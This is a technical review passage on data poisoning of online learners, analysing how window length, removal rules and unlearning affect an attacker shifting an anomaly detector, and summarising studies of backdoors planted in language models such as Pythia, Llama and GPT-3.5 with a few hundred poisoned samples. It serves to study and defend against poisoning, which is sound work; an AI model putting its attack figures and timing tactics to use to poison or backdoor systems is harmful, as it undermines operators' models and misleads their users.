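Suppose the planned intrusion lies a distance s outside the acceptance radius, in the direction the attacker drags the centre. One poisoned sample gets it accepted if M/n is at least s. With M = 10 and s = 1, one sample is enough for any window of up to 10 samples, but a 27-sample window takes three and a 200-sample window takes 20. The matched running averages take only two and 11 if the poisoned samples arrive in a row, because they give the newest samples almost twice the weight that the windows do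 (own arithmetic). So a short memory helps an attacker who needs one large error at a time he chooses.

A long window helps an attacker who wants a small, lasting bias from few samples. If s is only 0.05, one poisoned sample in a 200-sample window lets the intrusion through for 200 updates, and sending another every 200 updates lets it through permanently. With a 27-sample window, the attacker has to send one every 27 updates, and with strict replacement, he has to send every sample. For a given M and s, the best window length for the attacker is M/s, the longest at which one sample is still enough.

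Drift still limits how long the memory can be. In the earlier example of steady drift, the centre of a 200-sample window lags behind the true centre by about 1 even without an attacker (own arithmetic).

Wang and Chaudhuri (2018), in *Data Poisoning Attacks against Online Learning*, similarly distinguish two goals. In their semi-online setting, the attacker cares only about the final model. In their fully-online setting, the attacker cares about the total harm across all the models produced during learning. Their learner takes one gradient step per sample, so a change to one sample affects every later model. They calculate the effect on a later model as a product of derivatives, with one factor for each update in between. For a running average, every factor is 1 − α, which again gives the weight α(1 − α)^t. For other models, the factors depend on the later samples, so the effect of a poisoned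 sample may fade quickly in some directions and hardly at all in others.

### Whether a sample that leaves the window leaves the model

If the system refits the model from scratch, the new model is free of the poison once the last poisoned sample has left the window, because it depends only on what is in the window. The operator doesn't need to know which samples were false, which is an advantage over deleting suspected samples. Schoepf and Foster (2024) point out in *Potion* that retraining fails if some unidentified poison stays in the data, because training on it plants the attacker's trigger again. A trigger is a pattern, such as a small patch in an image or an odd phrase, that sets off a behaviour the attacker has planted. A model with such a behaviour has a backdoor.

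The harm from poisoned samples does not always shrink in proportion to the number that have left the window. If the model is a mean, the shift caused by 100 identical poisoned samples falls by 80% once 80 of them have left. But *Corrective Machine Unlearning* reports experiments on more complex models in which retraining without 80% of the manipulated data did not remove the harm from manipulating 1% of the training set. A neural network trained on a sliding window might therefore improve little until nearly all the poisoned samples have left.

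A poisoned sample can also keep affecting the model after it leaves the window if the system uses the poisoned model to label new samples. *Clean Data Can Still Carry Backdoors* (2026) reports that a backdoor can pass to a new model trained on the old model's outputs for clean inputs, but only if those inputs include the kind the backdoor responds to.

Many systems continue from the old parameters instead of refitting from scratch, so a poisoned sample can still affect the model after it leaves the window. For the mean, this remaining effect is small and short-lived. In the earlier example, each update moves the centre a tenth of the way towards the mean of a 99-sample window. A poisoned sample with M = 10 leaves a shift of 0.10 when it drops out, and 22 updates later the shift is down to 0.01 (own arithmetic). There is no such formula for a neural network, but research on machine unlearning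 has tested much the same situation.

Machine unlearning means removing the influence of chosen training samples from a trained model without retraining it. In *Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks*, Pawelczyk, Di and colleagues (2024) tested eight unlearning methods on an image classifier and on a small language model, GPT-2, that they had trained to judge film reviews. They gave each method the full set of poisoned samples, which a real operator would not know, and up to a tenth of the original training compute. No method removed every kind of poison they tried.

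The simplest of the eight methods was to keep training on the remaining clean data, as a warm-started model does once the poisoned samples have left its window. This worked well against poison meant to lower overall accuracy. With 1,250 poisoned images among 50,000, the classifier's accuracy was 69.6%. Ten more passes over the clean data raised it to 86.7%, close to the 89.2% of a retrained model. But the same treatment typically failed against targeted poison, which makes the model misclassify a few chosen inputs. An operator who watched only overall accuracy would wrongly conclude that the poison no longer affected the model.

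A standard check for unlearning, which uses the model's loss to infer whether a given sample was in the training data, can mislead in the same way. Most of the eight methods did well on it. Pawelczyk and colleagues also used a more sensitive test, in which they added random noise to some training samples, recorded it, and looked for a correlation between that noise and the model's gradients after unlearning. By this test, no method had removed every trace of the noise.

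Pawelczyk and colleagues offer two explanations, supported by experiments on linear and logistic regression. One is that poisoned samples move the parameters further than the same number of ordinary samples, so a limited number of update steps cannot reverse the shift. The other is that poison moves the parameters in directions in which clean samples produce almost no gradient, so more clean training does not help, however long it continues. *MUBox* (2025) also found that success in removing poison varied greatly with the type and setting of the attack.

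#### Unlearning the expired samples

*Unlearning-based sliding window for continual learning under concept drift* (Woźniak, Klonowski and colleagues, 2026) proposes UIL, a sliding-window method that removes old data from the model by unlearning it. The stream arrives in chunks of m samples, and the window holds L chunks. When a new chunk arrives, the ordinary sliding window resets the model and trains it on all L chunks. UIL keeps the model, unlearns the oldest chunk and then trains on the new one.

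To unlearn an expired chunk, UIL calculates the gradient of the loss on that chunk and corrects it for the curvature of the loss, which determines how far the parameters must move to cancel the chunk's contribution. For the traffic detector's centre, the curvature is the same everywhere, so the correction is exact and amounts to the subtraction (x − x_old)/n from the first section. For a neural network, the exact calculation takes far too much computation, so UIL estimates the curvature from a small random subsample.

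UIL saves computation by not revisiting the chunks that stay in the window. The computation needed for a full refit grows with L, while that for a UIL update doesn't depend on L. On streams that Woźniak and colleagues made from two sets of small images, UIL took 2.0 to 2.2 seconds per batch, compared with 6.3 to 6.7 for the ordinary window.

UIL recovered from sudden drift faster than the ordinary window when the images became noisy, taking 6.3 chunks instead of 17. It was slower when the labels changed for which clothes counted as fashionable, taking 13 chunks in one direction and 47 in the other, compared with 10.3 and 13.3 for the window. Woźniak and colleagues suspect that approximate unlearning works less well when the meaning of the classes changes.

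Another drawback of the faster method is that its approximation errors can accumulate. Each update may move the parameters up to δ away from those of a full refit, where δ combines the error of the unlearning step and what the model forgets about the retained chunks while training on the new one. After L updates the distance is at most Lδ, and the extra loss is at most (β/2)(Lδ)², where β bounds the loss's curvature. Making the window ten times as long therefore makes the bound on the extra loss a hundred times as large. For this reason, Woźniak and colleagues advise occasionally retraining from scratch.

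They also show that on a stream without drift the error settles at a fixed level, because each round of training pulls the model back towards the best fit. The proofs assume a loss function with a single minimum, which the neural network in their experiments does not have. Even where the assumption holds, the error settles above zero, and the bound allows part of that error to come from earlier poisoned samples.

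UIL uses unlearning to follow drift. Woźniak and colleagues don't claim that it guarantees removal of the unlearned data, and they didn't test it on poisoned data. Given the results of Pawelczyk and colleagues, a poisoned sample that UIL has "unlearned" should be treated as still present until the next full refit.

An attacker could also target the unlearning step. UIL builds on certified removal, which in its original form tracks its own approximation error. *Hard to Forget* (2021) describes poisoned samples that slow this method down. According to *A Survey on Machine Unlearning* (2024), they increase the error of the update until it passes the allowed threshold and forces a full retraining. The published UIL algorithm has no such threshold, so the same samples would probably leave a larger error in the model instead of forcing a retraining.

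### Whether later clean data washes the poison out

Under a most-recent-sample update, only later data can reverse the shift caused by a poisoned sample. In a running average that gives each new sample a weight of α = 0.02, that shift halves about every 34 samples.

But this depends on clean samples changing the same parameters as the poison did. In the linear model, suppose the attacker's sample has a nonzero value for an input that is zero in all clean traffic, such as the count of some odd string. If the model's error on that sample is 10 and α is 0.02, one gradient step gives the input a coefficient of 0.2. Later clean samples never change that coefficient, so the model keeps its planted response to the string. A model refit from scratch on each window would lose it after n samples.

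Many learners, including Wang and Chaudhuri's, use a penalty that pulls all coefficients towards zero. The planted coefficient then fades at a speed that depends on both α and the penalty strength. With a penalty strength of 0.01, each update shrinks the coefficient by 0.02%, so halving it takes about 3,500 samples instead of 34 (own arithmetic).

Large neural networks behave similarly. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) measured how backdoors in language models fade. They resumed training Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, and mixed in samples that taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger of three Latin words. Once the backdoor worked almost every time, they continued training on clean data alone for at least 1,700 steps of 1,024 samples each.

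In a run that used five fully poisoned batches, the backdoor's success rate fell roughly with the logarithm of the number of clean training steps. Each tenfold increase in clean training lowered it by about the same amount, so the backdoor faded more and more slowly. The speed also varied with how Souly and colleagues mixed the poison into the data. One backdoor faded faster than another at first but was the stronger of the two after 3,000 steps. They tested only three mixtures and drew no rule from them.

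Later training on clean data made the backdoor harder for a tester to find by accident. Just after the poisoning, the model sometimes also switched language when it saw a phrase that only resembled the trigger. The clean data soon corrected these errors but did not remove the backdoor itself.

In fine-tuning, where a trained model gets further training for a particular use, clean data eventually removed nearly all of the poison's effect. Souly and colleagues gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a model from Meta, poisoned samples that created a backdoor, so that the model answered harmful requests when a trigger was present. When the poisoned samples came at the start of fine-tuning, the backdoor's success rate fell almost to zero after about 100,000 clean samples.

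Far fewer samples are enough if they contradict the planted behaviour. The team also taught OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo to switch to German, then fine-tuned it on German questions with English answers. A hundred of these cut the success rate to below 30%. The two experiments differ in model and behaviour, so the gap between 100 and 100,000 is only a rough guide, but it fits the linear example. Ordinary traffic quickly reduces the poison's effect where it contradicts what the attacker taught, but an attacker can choose a behaviour that ordinary traffic rarely involves.

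In *The Power of Backdoor Absorption in Community Training*, Seddik, Souihi and colleagues (2026) use this fading as a defence. They study a model owner who hands out training steps to outside trainers, some of them malicious. A backdoor's "absorption lifespan" is the number of honest steps before its success rate drops below a chosen threshold. The same measure applies to the running average. With α = 0.071 and M = 10, the shift stays above 0.1 for 26 further updates (own arithmetic). They describe the fading by a decay factor per honest step. If that factor is constant, it suits a running average better than the Pythia run, where the decline is logarithmic and would outlast any lifespan estimated from the first few hundred steps.

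Their defence also assumes that the attacker does not know when training will end. If he did, he could poison the last few steps and leave no time for absorption. This assumption fails for most online systems. An online detector is in use after every update, and the attacker chooses when to send his intrusion, so he can send the poison just before it.

Poison may also make later clean data less helpful. In *Addressing The Devastating Effects Of Single-Task Data Poisoning In Exemplar-Free Continual Learning*, Pawlak, Twardowski and colleagues (2025) trained image classifiers on a series of tasks without keeping any old data. They corrupted the images of a single task, for instance by blurring them. A classifier that learned the tasks one after another did worse on earlier and later tasks too, whereas one that learned all classes together did worse only on the corrupted classes. These were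 broad corruptions rather than hidden triggers, so the damage would show up in accuracy. *BadGCL* (2026) instead presents a backdoor designed to persist while a model of graph data learns new tasks.

### Whether a longer window dilutes the poison

The usual argument for a long window is that it dilutes poisoned samples. If k of the n samples in the window are poisoned and each lies at a distance M from the clean mean in the same direction, the mean shifts by kM/n, so doubling n halves the shift if k stays the same.

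This assumes a fixed number of poisoned samples. If an attacker keeps sending them, so that they make up a share ν of the incoming data, a full window contains about νn of them and the shift is νM for any n. A longer window only delays the shift. With ν = 1% and M = 10, the centre ends up 0.1 away from the clean one whether the window holds 200 or 20,000 samples (own arithmetic).

A longer window may not dilute the effect of a fixed number of poisoned samples on a planted response. An example is the earlier linear model with an input that is nonzero only in poisoned samples, now fitted to a whole window by least squares. The clean samples contain no information about that input's coefficient, so the poisoned ones alone determine it. With k poisoned samples and a penalty of strength λ on the summed loss, the coefficient reaches a share k/(k + λ) of the value the attacker wants, provided that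 the clean samples determine the other coefficients. This share doesn't depend on the window length n. For λ = 10, one poisoned sample achieves 9%, ten achieve 50% and ninety achieve 90% (own arithmetic).

Souly and colleagues found much the same in large language models, where nobody had a formula to predict it. They trained models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch, giving the larger ones proportionally more text, and inserted 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random places in the training data. The documents taught the model to produce gibberish after a trigger. The attack failed on every size of model with 100 documents but worked on every size with 250, although the largest model had trained on more than 20 times as much clean data as the smallest. Those 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the 13-billion-parameter model's training text.

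The pretraining runs are only loosely comparable to learning from a stream, because few online systems train a model of that size from scratch and none of the runs involved drift or a window. They still show that the proportional argument can fail badly over a wide range of data sizes.

The fine-tuning runs are much closer to online updating. When Souly and colleagues taught GPT-3.5-turbo to switch to German, they set the batch size to 1 and never repeated a sample, which makes the procedure a most-recent-sample update. It also resembles a sliding-window system that refits its model from the same pretrained starting point each time. Whether the training set had 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 samples, 50 to 90 poisoned samples spread evenly through it were enough for the attack to succeed more than 80% of the time. For Llama, the formula they fitted to their results implies that a hundredfold increase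 in data requires only three or four more poisoned samples (own arithmetic), but they warn that the form of such a formula is sensitive to the data and the search settings.

The learning rate mattered more than the amount of data. When GPT-3.5-turbo was trained on 1,000 samples, cutting its learning rate to a sixteenth raised the number of poisoned samples needed for the attack to succeed from 20 to 90. With Llama at a constant learning rate, 100 poisoned samples at the end of training worked about as well as 100 spread throughout, but the attack failed if the rate had fallen almost to zero by the time they appeared. An online learner that has to follow drift cannot let its learning rate fall that low.

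All these results concern backdoors. They don't apply to the traffic detector's centre, because it has no parameter that only the attacker's samples affect. Where they apply, a longer window can help the attacker. Suppose a planted behaviour needs about 50 to 90 poisoned samples, however much clean data there is, and the attacker controls one incoming sample in 1,000. A window of 10,000 samples holds about ten poisoned ones, which is too few, but a window of 100,000 holds about 100, which is enough (own arithmetic).

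## How quickly an attacker can shift a detector that learns online

In the calculations so far, a poisoned sample could lie at any distance M from the centre and still be used in training. Kloft and Laskov analyse a stricter version of the traffic detector, which trains only on the points it accepts, those within r of the centre. A sample outside this sphere has no effect, so an attacker whose planned intrusion lies outside it has to drag the centre towards the intrusion in small steps. Kloft and Laskov calculate how many steps this takes, first when the attacker supplies every sample and then when honest traffic arrives between the attacker's samples.

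The detector starts from a centre computed on clean data. Its radius stays fixed during learning because the operator sets it by hand after looking at false alarms. If the radius were learned from the stream, the attacker could poison it too. The attacker can again only add points, but he now knows the exact centre at every step.

The displacement D measures his progress. If c₀ is the clean centre, c the current one and a the direction from c₀ to the intrusion (a vector of length 1), then

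D = (c − c₀)·a / r.

This leaves out sideways movement. Distances here and below are in radii, so r = 1. An intrusion that starts 0.18 radii outside the boundary gets through once D reaches 0.18.

### An attacker who supplies every sample

The attacker's most effective point is c + a, the point on the edge of the sphere closest to the intrusion. The detector rejects anything further out in that direction, and any other accepted point moves the centre less towards the intrusion. Each accepted point shifts the sphere, so the next one can lie slightly further out.

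Suppose the detector keeps all its data and began with n clean points. The k-th attack point then has weight 1/(n + k) and moves the centre by that amount. After i attack points,

D = 1/(n + 1) + 1/(n + 2) + … + 1/(n + i) ≤ ln(1 + i/n).

The inequality holds because each term 1/(n + k) is smaller than the area under the curve 1/x between n + k − 1 and n + k. Solving for i gives i ≥ n(e^D − 1), so the attacker's effort grows exponentially with the distance. Nelson and Joseph first proved this in 2006. Kloft and Laskov give a different proof and object that a detector that keeps all past data can hardly adjust to changing traffic.

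With a memory of fixed length, the weights stop shrinking. Under average-out, the rule that removes a copy of the centre, the update is c' = c + (x − c)/n. Every attack point lies one radius ahead of the centre, so every one moves it by 1/n, the thousandth as much as the first, and

D = i/n.

For n = 1,000, reaching D = 5 takes about 147,400 attack points if the detector keeps all its data and 5,000 under average-out.

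But D = 5 is much farther away than the real exploits that Kloft and Laskov tested, which lay between 0.06 and 0.18 radii outside the boundary. To reach 0.18, the attacker needs 198 points against the detector that keeps everything and 180 under average-out, a difference of only 10% (own arithmetic). At these distances the logarithm is almost linear, and the number of points the attacker needs depends mainly on n. A detector that has kept a million samples is hard to move because its n is so large. Kloft and Laskov therefore suggest a large n as a compromise when the memory has to be finite.

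### Whether another removal rule slows the attack

Average-out is one of four removal rules in the analysis. Oldest-out, the ordinary sliding window, drops the sample that has been stored longest. Random-out drops one at random, and nearest-out drops the stored sample closest to the new one.

Under random-out, each of the n stored points is equally likely to be removed, so the removed point is on average the centre. The expected step is therefore the same as under average-out, and the expected displacement after i attack points is again i/n, though individual runs can be faster or slower.

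Kloft and Laskov argue that the linear result for average-out also holds for oldest-out, because under both rules the attacker knows in advance which point will be removed. They don't derive the speed for oldest-out, which is almost twice as high as for average-out (own derivation).

Suppose the attacker has filled the whole window and the centre moves at a steady speed v per sample. He placed the newest stored point one radius ahead of the centre as it stood one update ago, and the oldest one radius ahead of the centre as it stood n updates ago. On average, then, the stored points lie one radius ahead of a centre that was v(n + 1)/2 behind its present position. Their mean has to equal the present centre, which requires 1 − v(n + 1)/2 = 0, and hence

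v = 2/(n + 1).

A running average with step size α moves by α per attack point. Setting α = 2/(n + 1), which gives it the same noise as the window, therefore gives it exactly this speed. Average-out is slower because it has a longer memory.

The sliding window's displacement takes a while to reach its final speed. As long as the points leaving the window are legitimate, the displacement after i attack points averages (1 + 1/n)^i − 1. The table gives the number of attack points needed for n = 1,000 (own arithmetic).

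| Detector | D = 0.18 | D = 1 | D = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps all data (1,000 clean points at the start) | 198 | 1,719 | about 147,400 |
| Average-out | 180 | 1,000 | 5,000 |
| Oldest-out (sliding window) | 166 | 694 | about 2,670 |
| Running average, α = 2/(n + 1) | 91 | 501 | 2,503 |

An attacker needs little more than half as many points to move the matched running average to a nearby target as to move the window there. This is because the points in a short attack are all recent, and the running average gives recent points more weight than the window does.

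Nearest-out looks like a better defence because if the attacker keeps sending points to the same place, each one replaces the one before it and the centre hardly moves. The rule also preserves the variety of the stored data. The attacker can get around it by choosing places where even the nearest stored point is some distance farther from the intrusion than the new point. That distance depends on how densely the stored points fill the sphere.

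Kloft and Laskov use a packing argument to estimate how far each attack point shifts the detector. If n small balls of radius ρ fill a ball of radius 1 in d dimensions, their volumes give nρ^d ≈ 1, so ρ ≈ n^(−1/d). Each attack point shifts the detector by roughly ρ/n. With 100 stored points, ρ is 0.1 in two dimensions, 0.75 in sixteen and 0.95 in a hundred (own arithmetic), so in many dimensions the points leave gaps almost as wide as the whole ball.

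Kloft and Laskov found the same result in simulations. They drew 100 points from a normal distribution in 2 to 100 dimensions, set the detector's radius for a false-alarm rate of 0.1% and added 500 attack points, each chosen to produce the largest immediate displacement. The displacement grew linearly with the number of attack points in every case. In few dimensions, it stayed comparable to that of the detector that keeps all its data. The slope rose with the logarithm of the dimension, and in the highest dimensions nearest-out was even less secure than average-out.

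Kloft and Laskov describe each web request by its sequences of three consecutive bytes, which gives 256³ possible dimensions. Even after removing the redundancy, they needed about 250 directions to preserve 99% of the variance in 1,000 requests. They then attacked a nearest-out detector that stored 250 requests, using 20 real exploits as targets. Every attack succeeded after replacing 2% to 35% of the stored requests, or roughly 5 to 88 (own arithmetic). The attacks progressed about half as fast as the average-out formula predicts, which Kloft and Laskov attribute to the approximations needed to turn an ideal point into a real request.

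### The ceiling for an attacker with a limited share

An attacker on a busy server controls only some of the traffic. Suppose each sample independently comes from the attacker with probability ν and from honest users otherwise. Kloft and Laskov analyse this case for average-out, assuming that the honest points have their mean at the original centre and, at first, that the detector trains on all of them.

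An attack point still moves the centre forward by 1/n. An honest point lies on average at the original centre, a distance D behind the current one, so it moves the centre back by D/n. The expected change per sample is therefore

[ν − (1 − ν)D] / n.

The forward push is constant, but the backward pull grows with D. They balance at

D = ν/(1 − ν).

Starting from zero, the expected displacement after i samples (honest ones included) is

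E(D) = [1 − (1 − (1 − ν)/n)^i] · ν/(1 − ν).

The detector's displacement rises towards a ceiling of ν/(1 − ν) radii, where ν is the attacker's share of the training points, and never passes it, however long the attack lasts. The ceiling is about 0.053 when ν is 5%, 0.25 when it is 20%, and 1 when it is 50%. Since ν/(1 − ν) is also the number of attack points per honest point, an intrusion D = 0.18 radii outside the boundary requires 18 attack points for every 100 honest ones. The attacker's share is then D/(1 + D), or about 15.3%.

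If the attacker had to place every point one radius from the original centre, the centre would settle ν radii away (own arithmetic). Placing each point one radius from the current centre raises this to ν/(1 − ν) radii. The increase is small when ν is 5%, but the displacement doubles when ν is 50%.

The memory length n does not affect the ceiling because it scales the push and the pull equally. A sliding window has the same ceiling. In the long run, a fraction ν of the stored points lie on average one radius ahead of the centre and the rest on average at the original centre, so D = ν(D + 1) for any window length (own derivation). Memory length does affect how quickly the displacement approaches the ceiling and how widely it fluctuates. Kloft and Laskov's bound on the variance goes to zero as the memory and the number of samples grow.

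Kloft and Laskov checked the formula by simulation with ν = 5%, n = 100,000 and honest points spread evenly over a disc. The displacement, averaged over ten runs of 500,000 samples, followed the predicted curve closely.

### Strict replacement and a memory of 1,000 under the same attack

The upper limit applies to the centre's average displacement, but an attacker may need the centre to pass the target only once. Two detectors with the same average displacement can therefore differ greatly in safety.

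The table compares average-out with n = 1, which is strict replacement, with longer memories once the displacement has settled (own arithmetic). The detector monitors a single number, and honest readings are normally distributed around zero with a standard deviation of 0.25 radii. The attacker has a 5% share and an intrusion 0.18 radii outside the boundary.

| n | Average displacement | Standard deviation | Samples to get halfway to the ceiling |
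|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.053 | 0.34 | 1 |
| 10 | 0.053 | 0.079 | 7 |
| 100 | 0.053 | 0.024 | 73 |
| 1,000 | 0.053 | 0.0077 | 730 |

With n = 1,000, the target is more than 16 standard deviations above the average, so the attacker has practically no chance of reaching it at this share. With n = 100, it is about five standard deviations above. With n = 10, it is within two standard deviations, and the centre will pass it regularly.

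With strict replacement, an attack point almost always moves the centre past the target when it is the newest sample, because it lies a full radius beyond the previous centre. It fails only when the reading before it was unusually far in the opposite direction. The attacker therefore usually needs to send only one point before the intrusion.

The attacker may not even need the point, because about 24% of honest readings lie above 0.18, and the detector would accept the intrusion whenever one of these is the newest reading. The attack raises that figure only to 27%. Strict replacement also triggers false alarms on 0.47% of honest readings in clean traffic, compared with 0.006% for a centre that stays at zero (own arithmetic).

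### When the detector rejects honest traffic

The ceiling depends on honest points pulling the centre back. If a detector trains only on the points it accepts, this pull weakens as the sphere moves, because honest points on the far side start to fall outside the sphere. The centre then moves faster, which excludes more honest points.

In the single-number example with a long memory, a 5% share moves the centre too little for this effect to matter, but with a larger share the effect can remove the ceiling. The backward pull from accepted readings grows until D is about 0.73 and then weakens. If the attacker's share exceeds about 36%, the attacker's push is stronger than this pull at every distance, so the centre never settles. The simple formula still predicts a ceiling of 0.57 at that share (own arithmetic).

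Under strict replacement, a much smaller share of attack points is enough to make the centre keep moving away from the honest data. Two attack points in a row put the centre about two radii from the honest mean, where the detector rejects nearly all honest readings and learns almost entirely from the attacker. If 5% of samples are attack points, the first such pair arrives after 420 samples on average, or sooner if the detector rejects an honest reading that falls between two attack points (own arithmetic).

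Kloft and Laskov's remedy is to watch the false-alarm rate and stop learning when it exceeds a limit f. In their model the detector then goes back to a safe earlier centre. They assume that honest traffic is symmetric along the direction of the attack, so that the resets themselves don't favour the attacker. As long as the rate stays below f, rejections can weaken the pull by at most a fraction f, and they can shift the average of the accepted honest points by at most f. The expected displacement then cannot exceed

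[ν + f(1 − ν)] / [(1 − ν)(1 − f)].

When f is zero, this equals the original ceiling, ν/(1 − ν). With ν = 5% and f = 0.5%, it is 0.058 instead of 0.053, so the brake almost restores the original ceiling. Again, the result doesn't depend on the memory length.

The brake keeps the centre from drifting indefinitely, but an attacker who controls a large enough share of the data can still get a nearby intrusion accepted while the false-alarm rate looks normal. In the single-number example, false alarms reach 0.5% only when the centre has moved 0.36 radii, twice as far as the attacker needs (own arithmetic).

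Choosing f is also a compromise, because ordinary fluctuations keep switching learning off if it is too low, and an attack can pass unnoticed if it is too high. Kloft and Laskov started from a false-alarm rate of 0.1% and measured how far it rose during attacks of up to 10,000 samples with various shares. They settled on 0.5%, which meant two or three false alarms on their test set of 500 honest requests.

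For real use, they suggest holding back new data, for example for 24 hours, until there is enough to estimate the false-alarm rate reliably. At the traffic level of the server they recorded, one day's requests would produce about 15 false alarms at a rate of 0.1% and about 73 at 0.5% (my calculation), so the two rates are easy to distinguish. But a 24-hour delay makes the detector up to a day late in adapting to drift. Drift also raises the false-alarm rate, so the safeguard can stop learning just when the detector needs to adapt.

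### Tests on recorded web traffic

Kloft and Laskov recorded 145,069 requests to a web server at a Fraunhofer research institute in Germany over ten days and drew 2,950 at random as normal traffic. For the attacks, they used Metasploit, a toolkit for testing a system's defences, to generate 69 samples from 20 classes of exploit. They altered details such as web addresses so that the exploits would differ from normal requests only in their harmful content.

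To calculate the share of traffic an attacker would need for each exploit class, they trained the detector on 1,000 honest requests and set the radius for a false-alarm rate of 0.1%. They then measured each class's median distance from the boundary in radii, D, and converted it into a share with D/(1 + D). The easiest class, an attack on a web administration tool called ALT-N WebAdmin, lay 0.058 radii outside the boundary and needed 5.5% of the traffic. The hardest, an attack on the WebDAV feature of Microsoft's IIS 5.0 web server, lay 0.179 radii outside and needed 15.2%. Five of the 20 classes needed less than 10%, and the other 15 between 13.2% and 15.2%.

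The text of the 2012 journal article gives the range as 5–20%, but the highest value in its table is 15.2%. *Online Anomaly Detection under Adversarial Impact* (Kloft and Laskov, 2010), a shorter account of the same work, gives 5–15%, which is consistent with the table.

Kloft and Laskov tested the predicted critical shares by simulating attacks for the two extreme cases. Against an average-out detector, the WebDAV attack failed with shares of 5%, 10% and 14% and succeeded with 16%, consistent with the predicted threshold of 15.2%. The WebAdmin attack failed with 4.5% and succeeded with 6%, where the predicted threshold was 5.5%. The runs locate each threshold to within two percentage points and agree with the formula, even though the requests didn't meet all its assumptions. However, they cover only two exploits on traffic from one server.

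Supplying 5% or 15% of the traffic is a minor obstacle for an attacker on a small site but a serious one on a large site. Kloft and Laskov argue that the amount required could become prohibitively large on a highly visible site. The server they recorded received about 14,500 requests a day, so an attacker would need to add about 840 a day for the easiest exploit and 2,600, or one every 33 seconds, for the hardest. On a site with 100 million honest requests a day, the hardest exploit would take about 18 million (own arithmetic).

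### What the guarantee assumes

Kloft and Laskov assume the attacker has more knowledge and freedom than he usually would. He knows the exact centre of the sphere and, in the theorems, can place a point anywhere inside it. A real attacker has to send valid requests, and not every point in the detector's space corresponds to one. Overestimating the attacker is acceptable in a security analysis because it makes the upper bound on his progress conservative.

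The analysis also favours the defender by assuming that the mean of honest traffic stays fixed throughout the attack, although drift is the reason for learning online. If honest traffic drifts 0.1 radii towards an intrusion 0.18 radii outside the boundary, the centre follows and the attacker has only 0.08 radii left to cover. The attacker's critical share then falls from 15.3% to 7.4% (own arithmetic). Drift in the opposite direction makes the attack harder.

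The detector is also, in the words of Kloft and Laskov, "admittedly quite simple". The ceiling on how far an attacker can shift it exists because the detector uses a mean, and honest points always pull the mean back, more strongly the further the attacker has moved it. Honest data doesn't counteract a backdoor in this way if the trigger never appears in that data, so limiting the attacker's share of the samples gives no comparable guarantee against the backdoor.

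The most important assumption for memory length is that attack points arrive evenly mixed with honest ones. If an attacker sends them all at once, their share is nearly 100% during the burst, and the relevant formula is i/n. With average-out and n = 1,000, a burst of 180 points reaches D = 0.18. On the recorded server, that is 1.2% of a day's traffic, far below the critical share of 15.3%. With n = 100,000, the burst would need 18,000 points, more than the server's honest traffic for a day (own arithmetic).

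The ceiling therefore applies only if the attacker's share stays below ν over every stretch of traffic about as long as the memory. A limit on requests per minute can enforce this for a short memory. A daily limit may be enough for a long memory, but the centre then also follows honest changes more slowly.

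## What attack experiments found under each policy

Kloft and Laskov's formulas apply to a detector that keeps a mean. Researchers have also attacked classifiers and neural networks, for which exact formulas are rarely available. Most of these experiments predate 2025. Their targets include learners that take a gradient step on each new sample or small batch, and models that operators refit on recent data.

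### Learners that take one step per sample or batch

In 2018, Wang and Chaudhuri attacked a linear classifier that took one gradient step per sample. Each stream had 400 samples, drawn independently from a source that did not drift. They used four two-class tasks: artificial points in two dimensions, handwritten ones and sevens, pictures of sandals and boots, and spam and legitimate email. They first trained the classifier on separate clean data, and its test accuracy without an attack was above 90%.

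The attacker knew the whole stream in advance and could alter a limited number of samples. Every input value had to stay between −1 and 1, so the attacker could not succeed by giving one sample enormous values.

Wang and Chaudhuri tried three ways of choosing which samples to alter. The Incremental attack repeatedly finds the sample with the largest effect and changes it a little. The Interval attack tries runs of consecutive samples and keeps the best run. Teach-and-Reinforce alters a block at the start of the stream and then spreads the remaining changes evenly over the rest of the stream.

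The Incremental and Interval attacks did best overall when only the final model counted, and Teach-and-Reinforce did best when every model during training counted. Wang and Chaudhuri designed Teach-and-Reinforce for the second case, reasoning that altering an interval of data most affects the models soon after it. They did not separately measure whether the effect fades, but fading would be consistent with the weights of a running average.

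They also compared three step-size schedules: constant, falling as 1/√t and falling as 1/t, where t is the number of samples so far. With the first two, the Incremental and Interval attacks altered samples near the end of the stream when they were judged only on the final model. When they were judged on every model, they mostly altered samples near the start, although Incremental spread its changes more widely on the image tasks. With the 1/t schedule, both attacks altered samples near the start in either case.

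All three attacks were most effective against the 1/t schedule. Its first step is 400 times as large as its last (own arithmetic), and Wang and Chaudhuri suggest that the models therefore depend too heavily on the first few samples. This schedule is a poor choice for following drift, because the learner hardly changes after a few hundred samples. The result is more relevant to a newly started system, where even a mean of all past data gives each sample a large weight.

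The constant schedule is closer to the most-recent-sample update, but 400 samples is a short test of it. On most tasks, the step size was 0.005 and the penalty strength 0.4, so the penalty alone shrank a sample's effect by only 0.2% per update. At that rate, the first sample would still have 45% of its effect at the end of the stream (own arithmetic). Corrections from later samples make the effect fade faster, but the experiment could not show what happens over a stream many times longer than the model's memory.

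#### Attackers who don't know the future

No real attacker knows the whole stream in advance. *Attacks on Online Learners* (Margiotta, Goldt and Sanguinetti, 2023) studies an attacker who sees only the current batch, the current model and past data, and who can change labels but not inputs. The learner takes one gradient step on each batch, then discards it.

The attacker moves each label a fraction a of the way from its true value to the value he wants the learner to predict. He wants the learner to end up close to his target, but he also wants to keep his changes small. Let d be the learner's final position on a scale from 0 (the truth) to 1 (the target). With very large batches, a linear learner settles at d = a. The attacker therefore minimises (1 − d)² + C·d², where C is the cost he assigns to changing labels. Setting the derivative to zero gives the result that Margiotta and colleagues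 prove by a longer route:

d = 1/(1 + C).

If the target is the opposite of every true label, the learner's coefficients settle at (1 − 2d) times the true ones and change sign at d = 0.5. In this idealised case, accuracy drops from 100% to zero as soon as C falls below 1. A small increase in the attacker's effort can therefore have a very large effect, and an operator can't infer from stable accuracy that the model is far from collapse.

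Margiotta and colleagues found the same kind of collapse in accuracy on real images once the attack passed a critical strength. It happened with a simple classifier and a small neural network trained to tell handwritten ones from sevens, and with two larger networks whose last layer was retrained to tell cats from dogs.

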